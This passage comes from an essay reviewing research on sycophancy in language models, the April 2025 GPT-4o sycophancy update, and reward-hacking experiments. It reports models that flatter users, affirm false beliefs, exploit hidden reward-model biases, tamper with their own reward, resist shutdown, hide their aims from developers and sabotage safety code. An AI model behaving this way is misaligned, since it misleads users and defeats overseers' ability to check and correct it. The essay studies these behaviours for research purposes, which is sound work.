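Su and colleagues also trained models to show a character trait only when a trigger word came before the question, using 500 examples with the trigger and 500 without. The trigger sharply raised the score for the trained trait, while the scores for the other traits stayed low. If flattery came with a broad set of vices, some of those other scores should have risen too.

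The flattering models did acquire one dangerous behaviour, helping with harmful requests. The researchers gave them 100 such requests, with a prompt saying that the model's highest priority was to validate the user. The original models never gave usable help. After sycophantic training, Llama did so 56% of the time and Qwen 45%, compared with 76% and 81% after evil training. The training probably didn't damage refusals in general, since sycophantic models trained with a trigger word still refused 96% of harmful requests when the word was absent. But helping a user who insists on obedience is a way of pleasing them, so a concept of approval could produce this result without a wider change of character.

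### Opinions and known falsehoods

In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for wider harm. They fine-tuned four open models, with 20 billion to 235 billion parameters, on a public collection of sycophantic answers, including some to opinion questions about politics and language research. They tested the models' truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests, willingness to lie, and answers to open questions about wishes and power. Measures of misalignment rose by less than five percentage points.

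The models became better at distinguishing text in the style of an AI researcher from text in the style of an ordinary user, and the improvement was clear in three of the four. This finding fits a sycophant but not a villain, because a character who wants approval has a reason to notice who is asking.

This training may have done so little harm because a model can agree with someone's politics without stating anything it takes to be false. Training on known falsehoods can have a much larger effect. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, then rewrite them three times to make them worse. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each level.

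The copy trained on the mildest mathematical errors gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions, compared with over 60% for the copy trained on the worst errors. These models wrote false answers when replying freely, but still gave the true answers a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. Of the eight persona directions tracked, those for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism moved furthest.

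Extremely wrong answers are a poor proxy for dishonest ones, however. One of the worst trivia answers had the Eiffel Tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico, which might suggest a joker or a saboteur. In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues dealt with this problem by holding the falsehood fixed. They took 12 facts from the news and created two training sets for a false version of each. They produced one by telling a model to assert the false version without admitting it was false, and the other by describing a detailed world in which it was true. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers.

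The detailed world caused less misalignment than the bare assertions for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on the bare assertions, misalignment had a correlation of 0.96 with how strongly the model still represented the true fact internally. The odds rule suggests that this is because a false statement is much stronger evidence of a liar when the network treats the speaker as knowing the truth. If the speaker believes the falsehood, the statement is weak evidence, because an honest but mistaken person would say the same thing.

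In these experiments, the user had not proposed the false answer. A sycophant has a motive to say that the capital of France is London if the user has just said so, but not otherwise. Training on unprompted falsehoods should therefore favour a liar or a saboteur over a sycophant. Training a model to agree with user mistakes that it recognises might bring in some dishonesty but much less malice. Researchers could test this by training two models on identical false answers, with the user proposing the answer in only one of the training sets.

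### Warmth and false beliefs

Training a model to sound warm can make it more sycophantic, even though the sincerely benevolent assistant should be warm as well. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply more warmly while preserving its meaning and accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies.

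The test questions covered trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In some versions the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and suggesting it was London. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm such beliefs, and their error rate on these questions was 11 percentage points higher. When the user also expressed an emotion, the gap in error rates was 12.1 points.

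However, the warm models also made 6.8 points more errors when the user had expressed neither a belief nor an emotion, and so had given no answer to agree with. Only about four of the 11 points therefore seem specific to agreeing with the user. For the rest, the models may have taken on a character who cares more about rapport than about facts, or the training may have made their answers less careful for some other reason.

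Several controls narrow down the possible causes:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on school mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.
- The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Errors ranged from 3 points more to 13 points fewer than in the originals, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the harm.
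- Asking three of the original models to be warm, without any fine-tuning, produced a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

On questions without a false belief, the gap between warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points when the user was sad, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. With sad users, the warm models seem to act like someone trying to comfort an unhappy friend. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in conversations between people, and that fine-tuning amplifies this pattern.

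The rewriting left the facts in each reply alone, so under the odds rule the evidence about the speaker came from the tone. People who soften hard truths tend to write warmly, so a warm tone makes such a person somewhat more probable. But the training replies also contained validating language, which is already a mild form of sycophancy, so tone and agreement were not fully separate. Ibrahim and colleagues propose adding examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. These would distinguish the sycophant from the benevolent persona, because both would be warm but only the benevolent one would disagree.

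### Agreement passed on through neutral preferences

Preference training can pass on a habit of giving in to objections even when none of the training replies show it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models 1,000 exam questions that every model could answer correctly, then objected to the answers in 11 ways. OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

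In nearly half of the DPO data, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred reply and Qwen3-0.6B, a far smaller model, wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, making the small model's replies the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

The mathematics of DPO helps to explain this. DPO adjusts a model as if each reply had a reward that accounts for the recorded preferences. When one model, C, writes all the preferred replies and another, R, all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the data is

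r(y) = ln( p_C(y) / p_R(y) )

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that C and R give to reply y. This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, as in the odds rule, with two teacher models in place of two personas. The student learns to write whatever is more typical of C than of R, including features that nobody meant to reward. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers. The log of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

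A search of the data found no examples of a model giving in to an objection, and only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn. A judge model found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the preferred replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one of the two replies accepted a user's false premise, it was the preferred reply 10.6% of the time. A developer reading the data would conclude that it rewarded honesty. Removing the 60,000 of 260,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce the effect. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone produced less than half of the increase, so a large part of the signal came from the contrast between the two teachers.

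The selection account can explain this if the student infers from thousands of small differences what sort of assistant wrote the preferred replies, then adopts that assistant's other habits. But the larger teacher was also more capable, and larger models generally gave in more often on this test. The student may therefore have learned the general manner of a large modern assistant, including its habit of yielding to objections. The 0.6% rate may not reflect candour either, because a model that imitates a very small one may keep its answer simply by taking little account of the objection.

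These results also help reconcile earlier findings about preference training, because its effect on sycophancy depends heavily on which models supply the replies. The official DPO stage of Tülu 3, whose data came from a wide mix of models, slightly reduced the rate of giving in. When Blank and colleagues regenerated the replies with the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

### Separate directions for praise and agreement

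The strongest evidence against a single sycophantic character comes from studying the network's internals. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three behaviours: repeating a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. The study used sums and simple factual questions that the model could answer correctly, and varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently. A model might call the user brilliant and then give the correct result, or repeat the user's error without a compliment.

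They found a direction for each behaviour and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, true and false agreement had almost the same direction, with a similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 this had fallen to about 0.07, so the network now represented the two kinds of agreement differently. The praise direction's similarity to either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 at every layer.

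Steering confirmed that the directions affect behaviour separately. Steering Qwen3-30B along the false-agreement direction changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the largest effect on either other behaviour averaged 1.0 point. The effects were less separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by as much as 7.9. Selective steering still worked in Qwen3-30B after the researchers removed the directions for the other two behaviours.

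Earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as if it were one trait because, as Vennemeyer and colleagues explain, a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behavior in the mix, so steering along it changes them all. Training data can also mix behaviors. Su and colleagues asked GPT-5 for flattery and servile agreement together, so their models' scores can't show whether learning one would have led to the other.

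These findings fit a bundle of habits more naturally than a single character. The directions for praise and false agreement are nearly at right angles, so any component they share must be weak. If both behaviors activated a shared representation of a sycophant, their directions would have that component in common and lie closer together.

### A defence of the persona account

A defender of the persona account can reply that complimenting and conceding are different acts, so a network needs separate means of producing them even if the same character does both. Steering along the praise direction may change the reply after the network has already represented who is speaking. On this view, steering is the wrong test, because the persona account claims that training on examples of one trait makes the others more probable, and two traits with separate directions could still increase together during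 training.

The warmth study gives this reply modest support. Training on tone increased agreement with false beliefs, but the part of the effect specific to agreement was only about four points, and the training data included validating language.

The defender can also question the test materials, since a compliment attached to the answer to 18 − 12 may reveal little about the speaker, while praise for a hopeless business plan reveals a good deal. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested agreement in more natural conversations but had no comparable benchmark for praise. Their methods also detect only linear structure, and they accept that the behaviours may share some nonlinear structure.

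A last option is to drop the assumption of a single sycophant persona. Human writing includes charming people who never concede a point and dour ones who always do, so a network that learned from it should represent charm and readiness to concede separately. Huang and Cai's finding that models trained with different recipes give in on different questions also favours many agreeable characters over one. But this version predicts much less, because if nearly any combination of habits counts as a character, selecting a character is hard to distinguish from strengthening habits one at a time.

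The two views would still predict different results in a cleaner experiment. Researchers could train one model to praise users lavishly while always correcting their mistakes, and another to praise users only when they are right. If training on praise selects a sycophantic persona, the second model should start accepting false claims, even though no training example shows it doing so. The first model would test whether explicit corrections can prevent this.

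### When ease of training reveals the prior

Su and colleagues' sycophantic models scored higher than their evil ones, and it is tempting to infer that flatterers are more probable than villains in the pretrained network. Under the odds rule, the inference works only if the examples of each trait are equally informative. If the odds against a character are D to 1 and each example multiplies his odds by k, the number of examples needed to bring him level is

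n = log D / log k

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior odds are 9 to 1 against the flatterer and 729 to 1 against the villain. If each example multiplies the odds in favor of either persona by k = 3, the flatterer needs two examples to reach even odds and the villain needs six. If an openly cruel reply is distinctive enough to raise the villain's k to 27, the villain also needs only two. The two personas would then be equally easy to train, so ease of training would not reveal the 81-fold difference in their prior odds.

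The formula also implies that the useful measurement is how soon a trait appears. Su and colleagues used 6,000 examples for each character and went through them three times. If the odds rule held even roughly, that much consistent evidence would overwhelm either prior, so the final scores would reveal little about the priors. The scores are also on different scales, because the judge looked for an intent to harm in one case and for excessive praise and agreement in the other. It is easier to fit a compliment than malice into a reply about car maintenance.

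The starting model creates a further problem. Su and colleagues began with released assistants, whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests and had probably done less to discourage flattery. Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy is typically well established by the end of supervised fine-tuning. If the two characters were equally probable in the base model, and post-training divided the villain's weight by 100 and doubled the flatterer's, the flatterer would be 200 times as probable as the villain in the released assistant, and that difference would come entirely from post-training rather than from human writing.

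Nobody knows how large this confound is. Wang and colleagues' version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned about as readily as the ordinary one, which suggests that safety training adds little resistance to some kinds of harmful fine-tuning. But in OLMo 3, DPO weakened steering along both the evil and the sycophantic directions, so post-training may build some resistance to flattery as well as to evil.

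A fairer comparison would start from base models and record how strongly each trait appears after ten, a hundred and a thousand examples. It should also compare the sycophant with the benevolent persona rather than the villain, using flattering and frank replies to the same questions. The cold fine-tuning in the warmth study is closest to the frank half of this comparison, but its replies were direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and a model could learn to write that way without caring whether the candle-shop owner loses her savings.

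## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what user approval rewards

The researchers in the previous section chose their training data, often to produce flattery. OpenAI produced a flattering model by accident in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, gave user approval more weight in the reward. How much this feedback contributed to the flattery depends partly on how often people prefer a sycophant's reply to a benevolent character's when the two differ.

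### Five days in April

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes how the company makes such updates. After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These signals reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published guidelines for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

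The April update combined fresher data with changes to memory and the use of feedback. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a frank reply to the candle-shop plan one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs data score the flattering reply two points above the frank one. If the thumbs data make up 30% of the total reward, the frank reply wins by 0.1 points. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.2, so training now favours the sycophant even though the users' tastes haven't changed. Neither of OpenAI's two posts gives the real weights.

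The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one exchange in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025). A user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential".

By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. In it, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and called the resulting replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

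### Why the tests missed it

Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good, but none of those required for launch tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

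Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a fuller account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Several candidate versions reached the A/B test, and the winner was known internally as HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Before the launch, employees created a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the problem.

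The A/B test could hardly have caught this because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had also used in part to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the test. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the replies by a different standard.

OpenAI then changed its process. It said problems with personality, deception or reliability could now block a launch even if the A/B results were good, and it would add sycophancy evaluations. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions early. In its first post, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in training. That will help only if OpenAI measures satisfaction by something other than return visits, since HH already did well on those.

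### The historical evidence on raters

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the main early study of what raters reward. It used 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the better reply in each pair. GPT-4 compared the paired replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. Sharma, Tong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features.

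Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which reply raters preferred, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful replies. With all else equal, raters might therefore choose the agreeable reply up to 56% of the time.

Even a small lean like this can matter over many examples. In the earlier invented example, each flattering reply favoured the sycophant by three to one. If raters chose the flattering reply on 56 of 100 distinguishing prompts, the 12 extra flattering choices would multiply the sycophant's odds by 3^12, or about 531,000. The real effect would be smaller, because the ratings provide overlapping evidence and raters can prefer frank replies for other features.

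Sharma and colleagues also tested a harder case, using 266 common misconceptions. They compared replies that convincingly agreed with the misconception with two kinds of truthful reply, one that only corrected the user and one that also explained why the user was wrong. They scored the replies with the preference model used to train Claude 2, a network that predicts which replies people or other AI models would prefer.

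The preference model scored the sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections to the sycophantic replies, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A benevolent persona that explains its disagreement therefore has a much better chance of being selected than one that only contradicts the user.

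The sycophantic replies in this test were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had selected the best of 4,096 attempts for each misconception. But the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so agreement didn't flatter them. Someone who believes the misconception might find the sycophantic reply more attractive.

The researchers found that Claude 2 became more sycophantic during reinforcement learning, both in its feedback on users' work and in repeating their mistakes. But it was already sycophantic when this stage began, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning accounts for much of the behaviour.

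### Raters in three datasets

Agreement is sycophantic only when the user is wrong or the matter calls for some resistance. Earlier measurements often did not account for this. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how agreeable each reply was. The model's judgements of inappropriate agreement matched those of a human majority on 92% of 299 test items.

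They applied this to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, users of an open website vote between two replies, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, which aims to capture diverse values, annotators from five countries choose among four replies. The margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

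| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin when the user makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin when the user makes an invalid moral claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreeable replies is modest, and part of it comes from cases where the user was right. Those cases barely help distinguish the sycophant from the sincerely benevolent assistant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement.

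The last row is the closest to a set of distinguishing examples, and its results differ across the three datasets. In Community Alignment, the franker reply won slightly more often. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable reply won by 23.4 points, or at least 1.6 times as often as it lost. Those agreeable replies may have come from models that voters liked for other reasons.

Thumbs ratings probably resemble Chatbot Arena votes more than the other two datasets, because real users give both without a researcher's guidelines. If so, the feedback OpenAI added would have favoured the sycophant on questions about the user's own conduct. The comparison is loose, though, because a thumbs rating judges one reply on its own and only some users give one.

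### Users who trust the flatterer

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, comes closer to showing what a product's users reward, because its participants judged replies about their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

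One test used 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum as ELEPHANT, all by people the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The human rate was zero because the researchers selected only posts with that verdict, which partly explains the size of the gap. The researchers got similar results when they replaced the Reddit verdicts with crowdworkers' judgements. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of plainly problematic actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

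Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model over eight turns. Some got a model that affirmed their actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the others got one that didn't.

People who talked to the affirming model were about 25% more convinced that they were right than people in the other group, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants in these studies often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". User ratings therefore can't reliably distinguish a sycophant from a candid adviser, because users may rate the sycophant highly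 for candour.

The comparison may be unfair to the benevolent persona, because the non-sycophantic model disapproved of the user's actions and there was no neutral condition. A kind adviser might find a better way to raise the same point. In another of the experiments, 804 people read either an affirming or a disapproving reply to an imagined conflict, written in either a warm, human style or a neutral, machine-like one.

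The warm style narrowed the sycophant's lead in moral trust (trust in the adviser's integrity). It did not significantly affect quality ratings or people's intention to return. Warmth alone might therefore make users think better of a frank adviser without making them reward it more. However, the study tested only single replies to imagined situations and did not include a skilled adviser who could acknowledge the user's side before disagreeing.

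GPT-4o's users eventually objected loudly. A user may mistake flattery about their own quarrel for good judgement, but the same enthusiasm for soggy cereal is easy to recognise as flattery. Over several days, users could also compare their conversations with other people's and notice that the model flattered other people too. Ratings of individual replies don't capture what users learn from these comparisons.

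### More than praise, but perhaps not a character

OpenAI said that after the April update, the model praised users more and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites Bloomberg's account of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and received them.

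In all of these behaviours, the model went along with whatever the user felt or wanted at the time, as an approval-seeking character would. To this extent, the persona reading fits. Flattery in the narrow sense doesn't explain all of them, because praise would tend to cheer up a sad user, not reinforce the sadness.

A simpler explanation fits equally well. OpenAI rewarded replies that users liked, and the model wrote more of them. Angry people often like to hear that their anger is justified, and people tempted to do something rash may like encouragement. Training could have strengthened each response because users had rewarded something similar, without any change in the model's character.

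In the experiments on insecure code, the main evidence for a change of character was that behaviour spread from a narrow task to unrelated ones. That evidence isn't available here because people use ChatGPT for almost everything, so thumbs ratings probably covered most of the situations in which the model later flattered people. We therefore can't infer much from its broad sycophancy about whether the network adopted a persona or learned many separate habits.

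The system-prompt change also doesn't show whether the update selected a sycophantic character or trained a habit of flattery. OpenAI said the change quickly mitigated much of the problem. The new instructions could have done this by making a different character more probable or by suppressing a habit directly, and even a committed sycophant might flatter less if the company asked.

It would be useful to test traits that win no approval from the user. OpenAI could give HH and the version before it the overnight job described earlier, in which the model finds its own mistake in a log that no one will read. OpenAI could also test whether HH tells two people in a dispute opposite things, or lies about its own work. OpenAI's word "disingenuous" suggests a speaker who knows better, but neither post reports whether the model internally represented the plans it praised as bad, which researchers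 with access to its activations could check.

No published record answers these questions. The offline evaluations are some evidence against a general turn to villainy, since a model with the toxic persona would probably have done badly on some of them. They provide little evidence about whether the model became a sycophant who hides his mistakes, because OpenAI had mainly used its deception tests to track progress over time, and its launch-blocking safety tests focused on malicious users. The screenshots users posted show some of what the model said, but people shared the most absurd ones, so they are not a representative sample.

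Outsiders had only a few days to test HH, and can't easily reconstruct its behaviour from later products. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, run through the company's API in mid-August and early October, and found that the balance of good and bad behaviour had reversed between them. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

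### One failure and several possible causes

The simpler reading concerns what the training changed. A separate problem is how much of the result came from the feedback and how much from a model that already leaned towards flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) has a formula that makes the difficulty precise. Suppose a model flatters with probability p on some prompt before training. In the notation used earlier for penalised reinforcement learning, the result is

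rise in flattery = p · (1 − p) · (m_F − m_K) / Z

Here m_F is the average of exp(r/β) over the flattering replies, m_K is the same average over the frank ones, and Z is the average over all replies. The term p(1 − p) is largest when the model flatters half the time and approaches zero when it almost always or almost never flatters.

If m_F is three times m_K, a model that flatters half the time rises to 75%, a gain of 25 points. A model that starts at 90% reaches 96%, and one that starts at 5% reaches 14%. A sudden, visible change like the one in April could therefore come from strong feedback, or from moderate feedback on a model that already flattered about half the time. Distinguishing the two requires the rate of flattery before and after the update, and OpenAI published neither in its two posts.

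Even those two rates wouldn't give the prior odds from pretraining, because the starting model had already been through several rounds of training as an assistant. The rollback returned users to a late-March version called GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of the versions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". In March, before HH was released, Altman and other leaders had received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

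User approval may have shaped GG too, so GG's sycophancy does not clearly favour an existing lean over the new reward signal as an explanation. OpenAI's first post describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, while its second presents the reward signal based on them as an addition in the April update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, but nobody outside the company can tell how much approval had already shaped GG.

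Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the excessive weight on exchanges that users liked, but OpenAI wrote more cautiously that several changes in the update may have combined to cause the sycophancy. Memory is a plausible contributor. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, across 14 models, that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points, without further training. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

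OpenAI is best placed to separate these causes because it often tests adjustments individually before combining them. It could measure the effect of the feedback by training one starting model with and without the thumbs signal, keeping memory and the other data unchanged. It could then repeat both runs from an earlier checkpoint with less assistant training to see how much the result depended on the starting model.

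## Models trained to satisfy a flawed grader

Many of the users who rated ChatGPT's replies favored flattery. In much of reinforcement learning, though, the score comes from an automatic check or from a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings, and both make mistakes. A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score from such a mistake without doing what the developer wanted. This resembles flattery, with the grader in place of the user, so several teams have trained models to satisfy a flawed grader and then looked for a flatterer's other traits.

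### Exploiting biases that training never rewarded

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built one such model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented news stories, research papers and other documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. One was that reward models give a recipe a higher score if it includes chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the biases but not the other five. The finished model exploited those five as well.

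The model exploited biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting because it had learned to do whatever reward models score highly, and the documents described what they score highly. Learning 47 separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would have given it no reason to exploit an unrelated bias. People who seek approval also go beyond what they have been rewarded for. A flatterer who hears that a candle-shop owner is proud of her lavender range will praise the lavender, even if nobody has ever rewarded him for doing so.

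The aim could still be a single concept, such as "reward models prefer this", with no further character attached. Besides supplying facts, the documents may also have led the network to produce an Assistant that behaves like the AI models they describe. The persona selection model allows for that, but it would mean that the researchers had created an approval-seeker by describing one, which ordinary training might never do.

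The researchers had also trained the Assistant to hide its objective, but the model sometimes revealed it when they had it write the user's turns. The concealment therefore seems to have been specific to the Assistant character.

### Traits that come with cheating

If pleasing a grader is part of a character, other traits should come with it. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested for one such trait, reward tampering. They trained a model from the Claude 2 generation on a series of tasks with exploitable scoring. An early task rewarded it for agreeing with the user's politics, and a later one for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the final test, which training had not covered, the model could edit the code that set its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%, and in seven of those it also altered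 tests that might have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 trials.

The study is weak evidence that flattery alone leads to worse behavior, because the rate is tiny, the model is old, and the checklist task had already rewarded something close to tampering.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues used milder material in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). Their dataset has just over a thousand short, harmless tasks in which the user explains how the answer will be graded and the assistant games that method. For example, when told that an essay's score depends on certain keywords, the assistant crams them in and neglects the essay. After fine-tuning on these replies, GPT-4.1 acted as an approval-seeker would, preferring graders who knew less about the subject and writing a generous scoring rule when it could write its own.

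But GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers, including fantasies of dictatorship, to about 12% of unrelated questions, and it tried to avoid being shut down in about 22% of tests. Seeking high marks doesn't explain either behavior very well.

A larger experiment used tasks from the training of Anthropic's products. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through synthetic documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training several measures of misalignment rose sharply. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its answers included reasoning about how to hide its real aims from its developers. When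 they had it work on a piece of safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials.

That code was meant to detect reward hacking, so a model that wanted only high scores might have had a reason to sabotage it. Hidden hostile aims are harder to explain this way, because they please neither user nor grader. Training that rewarded cheating on tests seems to have favoured a generally bad character over a sycophant, as training on insecure code did. This makes some sense under the odds rule, because someone who knowingly games a test deceives everyone who relies on the result, which is more typical of a dishonest person than of someone who is merely eager to please.

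### Asking for the bad behaviour

If the damage comes from what cheating implies about the Assistant, a developer should be able to prevent it by changing what the cheating implies. In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the training replies the same but adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the prompts, then removes the request before using the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method separately, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

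Under the odds rule, the instruction should bring the likelihood ratio close to 1, as the request for flawed teaching material did in the insecure-code example. Suppose the instruction is to write code that only has to pass the test, and that a dishonest programmer then games the test 95% of the time and an honest one 90% (these numbers are invented). Each gamed test multiplies the odds of the dishonest programmer over the honest one by about 1.06.

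During reinforcement learning, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues added one line to the prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable. This reduced the final misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. The result is strong evidence against the idea that cheating is harmful to a model in itself, because two models that learned to cheat equally thoroughly behaved very differently elsewhere, depending on whether they had permission.

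Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on three very different datasets: insecure code, the *School of Reward Hacks* examples, and a new set of replies expressing odd tastes in the arts, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Each dataset caused some broad misalignment. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The researchers suggest that the network associates all three datasets with malice and that the instruction accounts for this malice in advance. A network might link bad musical taste to malice, odd as that seems, because it associates such taste with trolling.

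The content of the instruction matters. In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a near-copy that only described a model writing code for users did not. The method therefore needs more than a mismatch between the prompts used in training and those used afterward.

Inoculation also works on traits that have little to do with character, which limits its value as evidence for personas. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When the training prompt told the model to speak Spanish, it later answered in English and often in capitals, and when the prompt told it to use capitals, it later answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation. The researchers suggest that an instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change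 the model's behaviour everywhere. This explanation applies equally well to habits, concepts and characters.

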